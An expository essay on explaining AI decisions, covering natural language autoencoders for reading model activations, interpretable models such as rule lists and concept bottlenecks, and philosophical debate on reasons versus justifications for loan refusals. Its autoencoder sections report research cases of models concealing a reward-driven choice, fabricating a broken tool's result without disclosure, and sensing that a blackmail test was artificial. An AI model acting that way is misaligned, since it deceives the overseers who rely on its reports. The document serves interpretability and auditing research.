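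Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break, at an adjustable strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the other endings were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

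The experiment shows that the reconstructor can translate a change of words into a change of activation that affects the output in the expected direction. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because pushing an activation towards "mouse" might produce "mouse" even if the model had not been planning "rabbit". The experiment also didn't test the description's invented details, which included lines of verse that were not in the prompt.

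In a second experiment, the edit didn't contain the answer. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt also included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The word "penalty" doesn't favour odd numbers by itself, so the model must have combined it with the rest of the prompt.

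Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the added direction works much like adding an instruction that even numbers are penalised. The activation would then influence the choice, but it might represent a belief, the task instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

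### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld illustrate their objection to the method with an example in which the verbalizer writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words, so the reconstruction might have been just as good if the verbalizer had instead written that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

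The reconstructor responds to statements about what an activation does, as the edits showed. But statements earn reward by moving its estimate closer to h, which false statements can also do. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example from Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev thought this mostly confirmed that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good.

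Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth helps reconstruction. Deleting a single true statement from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was noisy, and they tested only statements about the text the model was reading. Šekrst and Geld add that false statements on a related subject helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if reconstruction depends on how close a statement is to the subject rather than whether it is true. The share of false statements also stayed roughly constant during training.

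The researchers advise looking for recurring themes, treating them as hypotheses and testing them in other ways. This worked for the Russian answers because somebody could find the faulty training data. The advice is harder to follow when the claim is about a hidden belief. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined without mentioning that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions included a statement that the scenario felt constructed. Across many evaluations, such descriptions generally became less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that tracked how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

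They propose reporting the two parts of a description separately, and marking any claim about what an activation does as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. The reconstructor makes part of this testing easy. An auditor can edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the FVE is not evidence for the claim. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether its behavior matches the claim.

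The public description of the method was less cautious than the research. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes this literally will treat a description as testimony, or the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

### Starting from false descriptions

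Another 2026 experiment tested how much a good reconstruction depends on true descriptions. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used an ordinary warm start for one, and for the other they told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, for example, Claude wrote that the text traced the craft to 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

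The researchers called a statement plausible if it was true of the text, whether or not it sounded convincing. They had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the statements that each autoencoder generated for 1,000 new texts.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible statements after warm start | Plausible statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
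| Deliberately false guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, even though 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. The first autoencoder's share of plausible statements fell by almost two thirds while its reconstructions improved. So a rising FVE doesn't show that the descriptions are becoming more accurate.

False descriptions probably work for two reasons. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when everything else was false, and this word may carry much of the information that the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the closing passage about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also act as a code. If texts about textiles regularly produce false claims about fishing villages, the reconstructor can learn the connection.

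Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. That is good evidence against a code in the choice of words, but translation would preserve a code in the content, such as a false claim about fishing villages. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the scores of the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and an independent one, which seems a better way to find conventions that only the original pair shares.

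The experiment was small, using one fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the original set-up for that model. Even the ordinary autoencoder was wrong most of the time. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did considerably better. Of its statements, 64% of those about a text's theme were true, 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than either small autoencoder's.

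The training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers made Claude end every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer stopped repeating it within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. The repeated sentence took up space without giving any information about the activation. Training is less likely to remove a false sentence that varies with the text, because such a sentence can help the reconstructor.

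### Rewarding true statements

Descriptions of a model's activations can be informative even when many of their details are false. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by describing how each model's activations differed from those of the original model.

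*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply to the critics. Mossing helped develop the original method. The paper uses Qwen3-8B to test whether the descriptions help with practical auditing tasks. In one test, Qwen had to guess the date of a passage, the age of a blogger or the native language of an essay's author. For nearly every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations therefore contained information that the model didn't state when asked directly.

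In another test, a broken tool made a task impossible, and Qwen made up the missing result without disclosing it. Some descriptions of its activations then mentioned "mock license records" or fake audit results. When Qwen had not made anything up, only about 1% of descriptions suggested that it had.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce the false statements directly. For the last 50 rounds of training, they had a language model check each description and reward statements that were verifiably true, which substantially improved accuracy. When they gave the reward throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague and hedged, since a vague statement is less likely to be false.

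This remedy works only for statements that somebody can check against the text. The checking model is instructed neither to reward nor to penalize claims about the trained model's inner state. The reward therefore doesn't apply to the statements that most concern Šekrst and Geld, and more accurate statements about the text could make readers trust the unchecked ones too much.

More training isn't a reliable solution either. Results on all the tests improved during the first 100 rounds. Later, the reconstructions kept improving, but descriptions of how Qwen had solved mathematics problems became less informative. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information that is more useful for rebuilding the activation may displace information useful to an auditor.

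Scores on one test, which involved identifying whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, hardly improved after the early rounds under any version of the method. Bazzani and Mossing connect this with a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried several ways of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders. None was better than reading the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what the model would do with a different input. If so, even a perfect description of how the lender's model processed one application might not tell the applicant what would change the decision, and somebody would still have to run the model on an altered application to find out.

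## Models interpretable by design

Some models are simple enough that the whole calculation fits on a page. An applicant can work out by hand what decision a changed application would get, without querying the model or trusting a description of it.

### A rule list for rearrest

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. A learning algorithm called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida:

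1. If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 23 with three prior offences meets rule 2, so the model predicts an arrest. When he turns 24, rule 2 no longer applies and three offences are too few for rule 3, so the model predicts no arrest. It also predicts an arrest for a man of 19 with no record, but not for a woman of the same age with no record. A defence lawyer could find these oddities in a few minutes and ask the court whether it wants to rely on them.

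Rudin compares this list with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. On the Florida data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions, false positives and false negatives.

The length of the questionnaire makes mistakes likely. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for the three entries that the rule list needs. A defendant who can't see the formula also can't tell whether a mistake mattered. Rudin adds that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and that many judges may not know this. Its documentation suggests that the formula would be readable if the company published it, so COMPAS appears to be a black box only because it is secret.

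To find a rule list, CORELS looks for the one that minimises

(share of training examples the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, each additional rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS uses mathematical results to discard most of them without examining them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. The same objective works for decision trees if one counts leaves instead of rules. Older algorithms added and then removed conditions one at a time, making whichever change looked best at that step. They didn't search for the best model overall, so they could end up with 200 conditions where five would have worked as well.

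### Points and curves

A scoring system adds up small whole numbers. Doctors and criminologists have written them by hand for decades, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM can learn them from data. One of its models predicts rearrest within three years. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, one for any arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or over. The total s gives the risk:

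risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s))

A 30-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has one point and a risk of 50%. A 22-year-old with the same record would have two points and a risk of 73.1%, and a 45-year-old would have zero points and a risk of 26.9%.

The lender's rule can also be written as a scoring system, with one point for high income, one for low debt, and approval at two points. The refused applicant has zero. The points add up, like the SHAP scores of −1/8, but the scoring system also includes the approval threshold, so the applicant can see that one more point won't be enough.

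A generalized additive model replaces the points with curves:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability p of yes. The function g converts this to a convenient scale, usually the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ is the starting point, and each f is a curve learned from data for one feature. If all the curves are straight lines and g is the log odds, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

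People can read the model by looking at d graphs, one for each feature. The graph for age might be flat until 50 and then climb steeply. Because the features don't interact, going from 50 to 60 adds the same amount to every patient's log odds. People can therefore use the curves to predict the model's output reliably, which they can't do with SHAP scores for an arbitrary model. Some versions also include terms for a few pairs of features, which people can read as heat maps.

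### Asthma and pneumonia

In the best-known use of such a model, Caruana and colleagues published additive models in 2015 that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. In one term, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. The pattern in the data was real, although it looks medically absurd. Hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

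If a hospital had used such a model to decide which patients could safely go home, it would have tended to send home people with asthma, depriving them of the care that had made such patients low-risk.

This danger had come up in the 1990s, when researchers trained several kinds of model on pneumonia data. A neural network was the most accurate, but a separate program that learned rules produced the rule about asthma. The researchers had to assume that the network had learned it too, along with other patterns nobody had noticed, so they decided against using the network on patients. In an additive model, anyone can see the asthma term, and an engineer can delete or redraw it.

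Reading the model showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but not why. People who knew how hospitals treat asthma supplied the explanation. A reader without that knowledge might have concluded that asthma protects against pneumonia. Rudin makes the same point about criminal records, arguing that a feature's importance in a predictive model doesn't reflect a causal relationship with the outcome. Suppressor variables, such as the coat in the weighing example, can get large weights even in a readable linear model.

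Deleting the asthma term is also only a partial remedy. The hospital wants to know how likely a patient with asthma is to die without intensive care, and even a readable model can't estimate that risk from data in which nearly all such patients received it.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case against explaining black boxes has three premises:

1. An explanation that was perfectly faithful to a black box would be equal to it, and one could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
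2. High-stakes decisions can't tolerate this. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one.
3. For most such decisions, there is an interpretable model that is just as accurate.

She concludes that institutions should use the interpretable model and have no need for the explanation.

The first premise is convincing for surrogates that stand in for the whole model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes it in its definition of explainable AI, in which the surrogate is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful. Even a surrogate that matches the original model's outputs may rely on different features. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS by fitting a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Age and criminal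 history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can imitate a score that doesn't.

But a true statement about a single decision doesn't have to reproduce the model. "The lender would have refused you even if your debt had been low" is entirely correct, and anybody who can run the model can check it. Rudin also objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change the software finds may not be the easiest one for the applicant. One person may find it easier to save more money and another to get a better-paid job, and the lender doesn't know which.

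The second premise is a judgement about risk that depends on the alternatives. If only a black box could detect a certain cancer early, many patients would accept it with a flawed explanation or none. So the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

### Is there usually an equally accurate readable model?

There is good evidence that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes on tables of meaningful features, such as age, income and number of prior arrests. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures under the streets of New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain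 it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, which was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize.

These examples come largely from Rudin's own projects, and a skilled team that wants a readable model to succeed may work harder on it. Rudin similarly complains that researchers who develop complex methods tune those methods carefully and the simple baselines poorly.

She also has a theory of why readable models should be so widely available. The Rashomon set for a dataset is the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best. Because data are finite and noisy, many quite different models often fit about equally well, which makes the set large. A large and varied set probably includes a simple model. This was a hypothesis in 2019. Semenova, Rudin and Parr later tested it on dozens of datasets and found that different kinds of algorithm tended to perform about equally well where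 a large share of possible small trees were accurate. The theory predicts this result, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists for any particular problem.

Rudin considers a large Rashomon set an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them from many similarly accurate models. This is less reassuring for a loan applicant, because two small decision trees can be equally accurate overall while one approves her and the other refuses her. Either tree would show accurately how it reached its decision, but not why the lender chose that tree.

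Companies have a commercial reason not to look for simple models, since it is hard to sell a model made of three rules that anybody can copy. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal is to make anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This proposal seems easier to defend, because it doesn't assume the third premise and would produce evidence for or against it in each case.

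### Networks with a readable last step

The premise is much harder to defend for images. A rule about a single pixel would mean nothing to anyone, and Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm affects performance on raw data such as pixels and sound. The usual approach for images is to keep a neural network but make it pass its results through a step that people can read.

A prototype network compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, it might match the head to that of one clay-coloured sparrow in the training data and the throat to that of another. It multiplies each similarity by a learned weight, adds up the results for each species and picks the highest total. The comparisons that explain the prediction are therefore the same ones the network used to make it. According to Rudin, these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they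 were built from.

A concept bottleneck model first scores an input on named concepts, then makes its prediction from those scores alone, usually with a weighted sum. To identify a bird's species from a picture, for example, it might score concepts such as "red beak" and "striped wing". The original version, from 2020, needed people to label the concepts in the training data. Later versions let a language model suggest the concepts, but some suggestions were useless because a picture can't show them, such as "warm to the touch" for skin lesions.

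De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, instead took the concepts from a network that had already learned the task. They decomposed its activations into units that each respond to one kind of thing, then had GPT-4.1 name each unit from the pictures that most activated it. GPT-4.1 also labelled up to 1,000 pictures for whether the named concept was present. The researchers then trained a new layer to predict those labels and a weighted sum to predict the class from them. The table compares the result with the original networks, first with about five concepts accounting for 95% of a typical decision, then averaged over limits from five to 30 concepts.

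| Task | Black box | About 5 concepts | Average, 5 to 30 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

Making the models readable lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points. This is a big improvement on earlier bottleneck models, the best of which reached 62.2% on ImageNet with five concepts. But on skin lesions, where a mistake could matter most, accuracy was still nearly four points lower even under the looser limit.

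The readable step can also help people correct the model's mistakes. In one case the model misclassified a lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, mainly because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the researchers set that score to zero, the model gave the right answer. A dermatologist who looked at the picture and saw no such nests could have made the same correction.

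### Concepts that carry more than their names

This correction is only meaningful if the score for "nests" measures nests. Concept scores can carry other information as well, a problem called leakage.

Suppose a lender's bottleneck model scores a concept called "stable job" from 0 to 1. It might give 0.71 to applicants with steady work in one postcode and 0.74 to similar applicants elsewhere. The second stage, which predicts the outcome from the concept scores, can learn to use this difference. The lender would then wrongly report that job stability, rather than postcode, decided the case.

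Leakage can be extreme. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in an earlier bottleneck model with random words and trained it on the bird photographs. The model still came close to the black box's accuracy while using only one or two "concepts" per decision. This happened because the training procedure labelled each concept as present only in pictures of the species assigned to it, so learning a concept was almost the same as learning the species, whatever the concept was called.

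More careful labelling removes this shortcut, but with enough concept scores the second stage can still reconstruct the original activations, and the concept names then no longer explain its decisions. In the new model, real concepts were more accurate than random words when each decision depended on three to five of them, but about equally accurate when it depended on ten or more. The natural language autoencoders had a similar weakness, since false descriptions could still carry the information needed to rebuild an activation.

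Limiting the number of concepts keeps the explanation short and leaves less room for hidden information, although De Santis and colleagues say that it doesn't eliminate this leakage.

### How much of the model is readable?

Even without leakage, a bottleneck model doesn't show how it gets from the picture to the concepts, a stage that De Santis and colleagues acknowledge is still a black box. If the model detects blue-gray nests that aren't there, a user can see that it detected them but not why.

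In a 2024 paper, Madsen and colleagues object that the design of many supposedly interpretable networks constrains only one part of the model. A decision tree is constrained throughout, whereas a prototype network measures similarity between representations produced by an ordinary network. A person may therefore see that the throats in two images look alike without knowing which features made their representations similar.

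Attention weights are easy to misinterpret. Some older language-processing networks read a sentence word by word, formed an internal representation at each word, and then took a weighted average of those representations. The weights were easy to display, and many researchers read them as the importance of each word. But the weights apply to the representations, which can also contain information from other words. In "not good", the representation at "good" may already include the "not", so a high weight there doesn't show that the word "good" was what mattered. Jain and Wallace reported in 2019 that they could often substitute very different weights and get almost the same prediction. Other researchers replied that the network wouldn't have learned weights found this way, so the result doesn't make attention worthless as evidence.

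Modular networks have the same problem in another form. To answer a question about a text, such a network assembles a small program like find-max-num(filter(find())). The program is readable, but each module is a neural network with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests. If the "find" module has already filtered the results, the network may reach the right answer by steps that differ from the displayed program.

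A balanced decision tree with 4,096 leaves is fully constrained but too large for anyone to keep in mind. However, a decision about one applicant depends on only 12 questions, which the lender can print. Rudin describes a similar loan model in which meeting any one of a long list of conditions leads to refusal. One such condition is having a recent missed payment together with a high share of late accounts. Even if the list has hundreds of conditions, the lender needs to show the applicant only one that applies.

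That would be a short and true reason for the refusal but, as with the letter about debt, addressing it might not be enough to get the loan. A regulator who wants to know how the model treats a group of people would need a computer to search the model, much as with a black box. A model of this size is interpretable for the local question but hardly for the global one.

### A language model with named concepts

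The largest attempt to build a readable language model is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. It has 8 billion parameters and writes by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64, instead of always predicting the next token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Madsen also co-wrote the objection about partly constrained models, and the new paper says that the design provides specific kinds of explanation but doesn't make the whole model understandable.

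Before training, an automatic system labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 named concepts, ranging from broad subjects to tones such as sarcasm. The model then learned to split its last activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, and u is a similar sum for about 100,000 further concepts that the model found for itself and nobody has named. The remainder ε is whatever is left. The final step is linear, so the score for each possible token y is also a sum of three parts:

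score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the list of weights for that token. One can break the first part down further, concept by concept. In the final version, no more than 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any token.

This breakdown is exact, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues emphasise, but ε is defined as h − k − u, so the parts would add up exactly even if the concepts had been chosen at random. Exactness therefore doesn't show whether the model relies on the concepts, which is what matters. The completeness axiom for attributions has the same weakness.

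There is some evidence that the model relies mostly on its concepts. On average, they account for about 88% of the size of the contributions to a token's score, though this figure includes the unnamed concepts. The model's announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the researchers trained a smaller model without the remainder, its abilities suffered so much that they decided to keep the remainder.

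They also tested whether pushing the model towards a concept changed its writing. A language model scored how strongly the concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average was 0.03 without a push and 1.07 with one, compared with 0.91 when the researchers described the concept in the prompt instead. At first, about a third of the concepts never became active however hard the researchers pushed. A second, shorter stage of training raised the average to 1.25. That stage included some practice in responding to pushes, but most of the improvement probably came from the rest of the training, since the average in a trial run reached 1.21 without the practice and 1.24 with it. These results show that the concepts can be used to control what the model writes, but they are weaker evidence that the same concepts cause the text it writes when nobody is pushing.

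### What readability cost the language model

The table compares Steerling with ordinary models of similar size. The first column of scores shows the basic models' averages on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The second shows the averages on six tests for versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Basic version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
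| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The basic version is about 11% below the average of its rivals, and the gap is much larger for the version people would talk to. The rivals date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

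Part of the gap is due to computation rather than readability, since the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much. Some of the researchers' training choices for Steerling also went wrong. For much of the first run, they masked so many words that its general knowledge scores fell, and they had to repair this later.

A fairer test is to train the same model with and without the concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did this with smaller models, over a thousandfold range of computation, and concluded that the concepts reduced performance only slightly and that the loss didn't grow with scale. The trend is hard to measure precisely, because the list of concepts stayed the same length while the models grew. The concept machinery made up 89% of the parameters in a network with 10 million, compared with 4% in Steerling. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that making models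 readable must reduce their performance more as they grow.

Few people have used the model so far. In June 2026 the company offered the instruction version to invited partners as a research preview (Plant and Guo, *Introducing Clarity*, 2026).

### Networks with few connections

Steerling's readable part comes at the end, after an ordinary large network has done most of the computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead tried constraining the entire network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to follow.

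They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, and another registered whether it was single or double. A later part of the network used the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second's to copy its type.

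Another circuit controlled whether the model closed a list with one bracket or two. It measured how deeply the list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. In simplified numbers, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 2/10 = 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did, even with the rest of the network running. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error. The model's answers on short lists would not have revealed this weakness.

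Weight-sparse transformers are interpretable by design in a looser sense than rule lists are. Nobody decides in advance what a neuron will mean, but the design makes it feasible to work out circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day for each circuit studied. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

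At a given size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting code. Making it larger improves both ability and readability, but the OpenAI researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse networks are also so inefficient to train and run that they are unlikely ever to match the best models.

The researchers have therefore begun to train a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with layers that translate between the two networks' activations, so that people can interpret the sparse network instead of the original. Their results are preliminary. A sparse network used this way is a surrogate, so whatever people find in it would need to be tested on the original model, as in the experiment with Dallas and Texas.

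## What an explanation is worth to the person affected

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant may want an explanation of how the lender reached the decision, or a justification, which addresses whether the decision was right. A decision can have either one without the other.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives an example of each case. In one, a simple, published formula ranks patients who need an organ. It weighs the proper medical factors, but it also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Nobody should accept this formula, even though everybody can understand it. In the other, doctors are justified in using paracetamol because there is good evidence that it relieves pain, although researchers still don't fully understand how.

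Philosophers make a related distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is the consideration somebody acted on, whether it was good or bad. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action. If a loan officer refuses an applicant because of her race and then writes that her debts are high, the debts may be a good normative reason for refusing, but her race was the motivating one.

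### Whether a model has reasons

Letters about automated decisions often describe the model as if it were a loan officer who considered the applicant's debts and found them too high. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to describe a model this way.

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends this way of speaking. He argues that people can often judge whether an automated decision is justified if the explanation resembles an everyday one, in terms of beliefs and desires, and tracks how the system behaves. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it were a rational agent. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli accepts that such an explanation may leave out most of the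 computation and may not even be faithful to it.

One could say of the loan rule that the model wants borrowers who will repay and believes that only people with high income and low debt will do so. This explanation predicts every decision correctly, whether the lender runs the checking program, the table program or the minimum program. It would help an applicant who wants to know what the lender will do next, but she can't learn from it whether the program read her debt figure.

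In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) want explanations to stay closer to the computation. They imagine a hiring manager, Herbert, who places a Black woman named April among his top three candidates, while a decision support system leaves her off its shortlist. Herbert has good but inconclusive reasons for choosing her, such as her grades and work experience. The system may be biased against her, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert can't tell which, he has no good basis for following or overruling the system, and Baum and colleagues conclude that he can't properly bear responsibility for the result.

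They therefore want the system to provide its motivating reasons. They count a piece of information as one of the system's reasons if it played the right role in determining the output, even if the system isn't aware of it. By this definition, the three loan programs can have different reasons for the same refusal. The checking program refused the applicant because of her income alone, while the minimum program also used a score for her debt.

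Baum and colleagues acknowledge that such reasons may be hard to find in a neural network, because the network may have no decision process of the relevant kind, or people may be unable to access or understand it. They reply that explanations of human actions are also useful approximations of something far more complex.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that both accounts are mistaken. Theories of reasons fall into two main families. The first connects a motivating reason with the states that cause or dispose someone to act, and holds that having such a reason involves taking something to count in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the internal states of a black box could amount to such an attitude. In the second, giving a reason means showing what made the decision seem good to the decision-maker. Whoever gives the reason has to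 assume that the decision-maker had recognisable concerns and beliefs, and should be able to answer further questions about what it valued. Graff argues that neither black boxes nor the methods for explaining them meet these conditions. Graff prefers to call the outputs of these methods causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons could lead people to expect too much and rely on the system too heavily.

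This dispute is partly about the word "reason". Baum and colleagues require only that the information influenced the output, and Graff could accept that as a causal explanation. But the warning matters to the refused applicant. If the lender tells her that the model considered her debts too high, she may ask why that amount is too high, or whether her recent promotion made a difference. A loan officer who had made the decision could answer. The people who chose the model and its approval threshold also have reasons, which she can sensibly ask them to defend.

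### Asking for a justification instead

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that credit applicants need a justification more than a technical explanation. Methods like LIME and SHAP mainly serve developers who want to improve a model. In earlier research that Górski describes, lawyers saw passages in which such methods had highlighted the parts most relevant to a classifier's decision. The lawyers, who were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument, weren't sure how to interpret the highlighting. Górski calls it a regulatory fiction when a company satisfies a transparency rule by giving people information they can't use.

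Górski compares the lender with a court. People expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe what happened in their brain or mind during the hearing. A judge who consults an expert can't merely write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't merely point to a credit score. Its letter should set out the facts, the legal and contractual provisions and the reasoning, in a form that lets the applicant respond.

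He suggests that language models might eventually write these justifications, using the applicant's data and the output of explanation methods. Because language models can invent facts, he would add a layer of logical rules written by experts. Even with those rules, this method could easily produce another letter like the one about debt, which states a true fact and applies a respectable principle of lending but isn't a good account of why the lender refused.

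The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks this need not matter. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, describe her view that a bank may give any legitimate reason consistent with the data, such as a low income or a low credit score, even if that isn't why it refused the applicant. The applicant's race would not be a legitimate reason.

Babic and Cohen object that people use reasons to plan. In one of their examples, two pilots fly one behind the other. The leader slows down because the cloud has thickened, but says it was because the planes had drifted too far apart. Either would be a good reason to slow down. But the next time the cloud thickens, the second pilot won't expect the leader to slow, and the planes may collide. They also imagine a judge whose sentencing is racist even though each sentence comes with an acceptable reason. The judge gives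 Black defendants harsh sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never uses this reason against white defendants.

The pilot example applies to the refused applicant, who would pay off her debt because of the letter and then be surprised by a second refusal.

Babic and Cohen nevertheless argue, in their 2026 paper with Savulescu, that justification is the right goal for black boxes. They still think post-hoc methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so. Since nobody can extract such reasons from very complex models, they would rather ask for normative reasons, which people can provide.

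They give the example of Tom, who is 57th of 100 patients waiting for a kidney. The first 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The last 50, including Tom, are Black, in their twenties and in good health. A list of the features that most affected Tom's position would miss the main problem, the order of the whole queue. The people who run the system would have to defend that order with arguments about medical need, expected survival and equal treatment. Babic and colleagues extend this argument to loans, and say that a right to a justification is what really matters to people subject to automated decisions.

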